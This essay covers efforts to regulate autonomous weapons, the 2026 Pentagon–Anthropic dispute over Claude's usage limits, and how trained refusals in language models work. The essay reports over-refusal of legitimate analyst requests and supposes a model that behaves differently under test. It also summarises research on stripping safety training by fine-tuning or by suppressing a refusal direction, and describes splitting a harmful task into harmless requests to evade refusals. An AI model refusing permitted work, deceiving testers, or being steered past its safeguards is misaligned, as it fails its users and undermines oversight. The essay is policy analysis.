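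In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the Red Cross's president, jointly asked governments to agree on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The main chance to start negotiating one was the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. The 1980 convention has separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had already agreed on what a text on autonomous weapons might contain, without settling whether it would be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding text, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

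About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the convention works by consensus among 128 states, so any one of them could have blocked it. Talks ran until after four in the morning on 21 November. The states agreed that the experts would spend two years developing an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* reports that Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, said the result could combine binding and voluntary parts.

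Thöni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, both called this a significant achievement. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that, the month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported negotiating an instrument. A diplomat from a country in favour of new law told reporters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). That seems fair, because the experts now have a mandate to write something, but the states that opposed a treaty can still block one in 2028.

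Supporters could instead leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves, as InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials now suggest. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. This route is quicker because no country has a veto, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. Without them, a treaty on autonomous weapons would mostly bind countries that weren't going to build many. It might still make such weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use. The Red Cross is still pressing for the more ambitious of its two proposed bans. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post of 3 December, calls a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons urgent.

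### The case against binding rules

The first military objection to requiring a human decision before every attack is that some decisions must be made too quickly. Nobody could approve each shot that a ship's automatic guns fire at a salvo of incoming missiles. Drones attacking in large numbers would create the same problem on land, and jamming can cut a drone off from the pilot who would make the decision.

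In a 2022 policy called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, Britain's defence ministry ruled out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase might mean that a person approves each shot, or only that a person set the weapon's limits a day earlier. A House of Lords committee complained in *Proceed with Caution* (2023) that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon and urged it to adopt one, but the government declined. Because the policy is vague, a minister might be able to drop the human decision in practice without announcing any change.

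American policy is similarly flexible. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, rewritten in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It requires senior officials to review many new systems but doesn't ban them. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth, the defence secretary, promised "hard-nosed realism" about responsible AI and ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Under that approach, the law sets the limit on what a machine may do. The law doesn't specifically ban fully autonomous weapons, and the United States opposed creating such a ban in Geneva.

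The argument that governments find most persuasive is that their enemies won't hold back. This is Clausewitz's reciprocal action again, in which a side that limits itself gives the other an advantage. Recent events partly support the argument. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Russia also did the most to obstruct the Geneva talks.

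But rival governments have sometimes agreed to give up a weapon. They banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had come to rely on them, and the United States, Russia and China all accepted the ban. The precedent is only mildly encouraging, because blinding lasers offered little that a rifle didn't, while autonomy offers much more by letting a drone keep working despite jamming.

Ukraine's position is more surprising because it is fighting Russia with drones and has tested autonomous ones, yet LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists it among the countries that supported or would have accepted a binding protocol. A government can use a weapon because no rule binds its enemy, and still want such a rule. Ukraine's position suggests that a country that uses autonomous weapons can still support regulating them.

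Checking compliance may be harder than agreeing on the rule. The truces in the trenches held partly because each side could see and hear whether the other was complying. A government can't see whether a rival's drones need human permission to strike, because the same drone, camera and computer can work either way. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could tell only by examining the wreckage. A better-prepared army would leave less evidence, and a software update could turn a legal weapon into an illegal one the night before an attack.

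Some of the proposed rules, however, don't depend on the enemy following them too. An army has its own reason to avoid an unpredictable weapon, because it may hit the army's own troops. But the ban on targeting people would require a real sacrifice, because an army would want a jammed drone to search for enemy soldiers.

### Training a machine to refuse

An alternative to forbidding the machine is to build something like a conscience into it. Arkin's ethical governor would have done this with a list of constraints, whereas a language model learns to refuse.

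1. The developer writes down principles, such as not helping anyone to commit a massacre.
2. The model drafts several answers to each of many requests, some harmless and some not.
3. People, or another model, judge which answers fit the principles best.
4. Training adjusts the model so that answers like those become more likely.

The outcome is a tendency rather than a rule. Unlike a list of rules, it can cover situations nobody foresaw, but no engineer can inspect the finished model and locate a prohibition on massacres.

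Researchers have found that a model's owner can easily weaken its tendency to refuse. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of a commercial model's safety training with ten examples of bad behaviour, at a cost of less than 20 cents. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in each of 13 openly available models depended largely on one pattern of internal activity, and that suppressing it made the model comply. All these models are old, and newer ones may resist better. An army with its own copy of a model and its own engineers would still have a great advantage over whoever trained it.

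A model may also refuse the wrong things. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the record in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic describes Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. An analyst who reads a threatening message isn't threatening anybody, and refusing to help him might lead to deaths. A model that learned to avoid violent subjects could refuse him and then help to plan an attack described in neutral language, whereas the mutineers of 1917 knew which order they objected to.

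A user can also hide the purpose of a task by dividing it up. One request is for a list of vehicles, another for the roads they use, and a third for the hour when they will be close together. Each request is harmless by itself. Kelman described how routine of this kind weakens people's inhibitions, and it would work at least as well on a model that receives each request separately.

Armies object even to refusals that work as intended. Commanders need to know before a battle what their equipment will do, and they can't plan around a system that may unpredictably refuse an order. Soldiers may refuse too, but commanders know them, can argue with them, and can enforce orders under military law. Elected governments, which answer for their wars, also have reason to resent a private company that decides which of those wars its software will assist.

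### Anthropic and the Pentagon

All these objections came up in 2026, when the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, quarrelled with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a version called Claude Gov with fewer restrictions. In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement with the defence department worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked it to drop every remaining restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

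These limits still permitted many military uses. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and weapons development, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, objected to autonomous weapons more because of the risk of error than out of mercy. He told the department that Claude couldn't yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. A more reliable model might remove that objection.

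On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. If he refused, the department would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts a company out of defence work, or it might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the two threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March.

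The department feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary who made the case, also said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials phoned the company in real time to ask. He complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState, relying on media reports in the court record, identifies the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

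Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She found no evidence that the company could sabotage anything. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it can't change it, switch it off or see what the military asks it. The two limits were "purely contractual", and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

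On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She didn't think Congress had meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

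The two rulings seem to describe different products, one limited only by contract and the other by restrictions built into the model. Claude Gov probably had both kinds of limit, since Anthropic's training shaped its behavior wherever it ran. But nothing Lin describes would have stopped an officer who ignored the contract from asking it to help an autonomous weapon, and nobody has shown publicly whether it would have refused. The dispute was mostly about the contractual limits, but the appeals court's reasoning also covers trained refusals. If that reasoning stands, the Pentagon has a legal ground for excluding a company that trains its model to refuse.

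The panel's ruling may not stand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

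An official told the BBC on 5 October that the Pentagon had already stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. People familiar with the matter said that Claude had been in use until the week before, including in operations in the war against Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's order. The department now has contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that it is adopting "military-tuned" models.

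OpenAI describes limits similar to those Anthropic wouldn't give up. OpenAI's contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance and using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). How much the two companies differ depends on who decides what counts as directing a weapon.

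### Who can switch the limit off

The Pentagon took a little over seven months to get rid of a model whose maker had refused two uses. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems are "not just plug and play". That is a real obstacle for a government in a hurry, but Hegseth could turn to other suppliers. France in 1917 couldn't have replaced half its army even in seven years, so Pétain had to give the soldiers some of what they asked for.

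A treaty is harder to get out of than a contract, because a government that wants to leave usually has to say so publicly and wait some months, which warns everyone else. It can also stay in the treaty and cheat, and if the treaty covers software, it might not be caught. Removing a model's trained refusals can attract even less notice, since retraining takes a few engineers and no announcement.

Machines also either all refuse or all obey. Suppose a president planning a coup needs at least 15 of his 20 battalions to obey. The table compares human battalions that decide independently with 20 robot battalions running copies of one program.

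| Chance that a given battalion obeys | Coup succeeds with soldiers | Coup succeeds with one program |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 70% | 42% | 70% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% |

If soldiers are fairly likely to refuse, they are a much better safeguard than the program. If nearly all of them obey, the program is better, because the few battalions that refuse can't stop a coup, while one refusal by the program stops it entirely. Real battalions don't decide independently, because both obedience and mutiny spread among them, as mutiny did in 1917.

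The program keeps its advantage in the last row only if the president can't find out beforehand what it will do. He can't rehearse a coup with human officers, because sounding them out may get him arrested. He can test the same order on a model a thousand times in private, and if it refuses, he can have it retrained or buy another. While the Pentagon was using Claude, it tested each new model before approving it. It had good reasons to, but such tests could also reveal which orders a model won't follow. A model might be trained to behave differently during tests, but nobody should want a weapon that does so.

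Training machines to refuse also carries a danger, because whoever trains them decides what they will refuse. A company could train a model to disobey everyone except itself. Hegseth exaggerated what Anthropic had asked for when he complained of a veto, but the worry behind his complaint is sound, because one company would be setting limits that otherwise depend on the separate consciences of thousands of soldiers.

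Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that military AI obey the law rather than any one person, and that outsiders check it for hidden loyalties. Arkin's two key-holders were an early version of this. If the ministry, the courts, the legislature and the manufacturer all had to agree to any change in what an army's machines will refuse, a president who wanted to turn them on his own citizens would have to persuade or replace many people, and so would again need some of the human cooperation he was trying to avoid.
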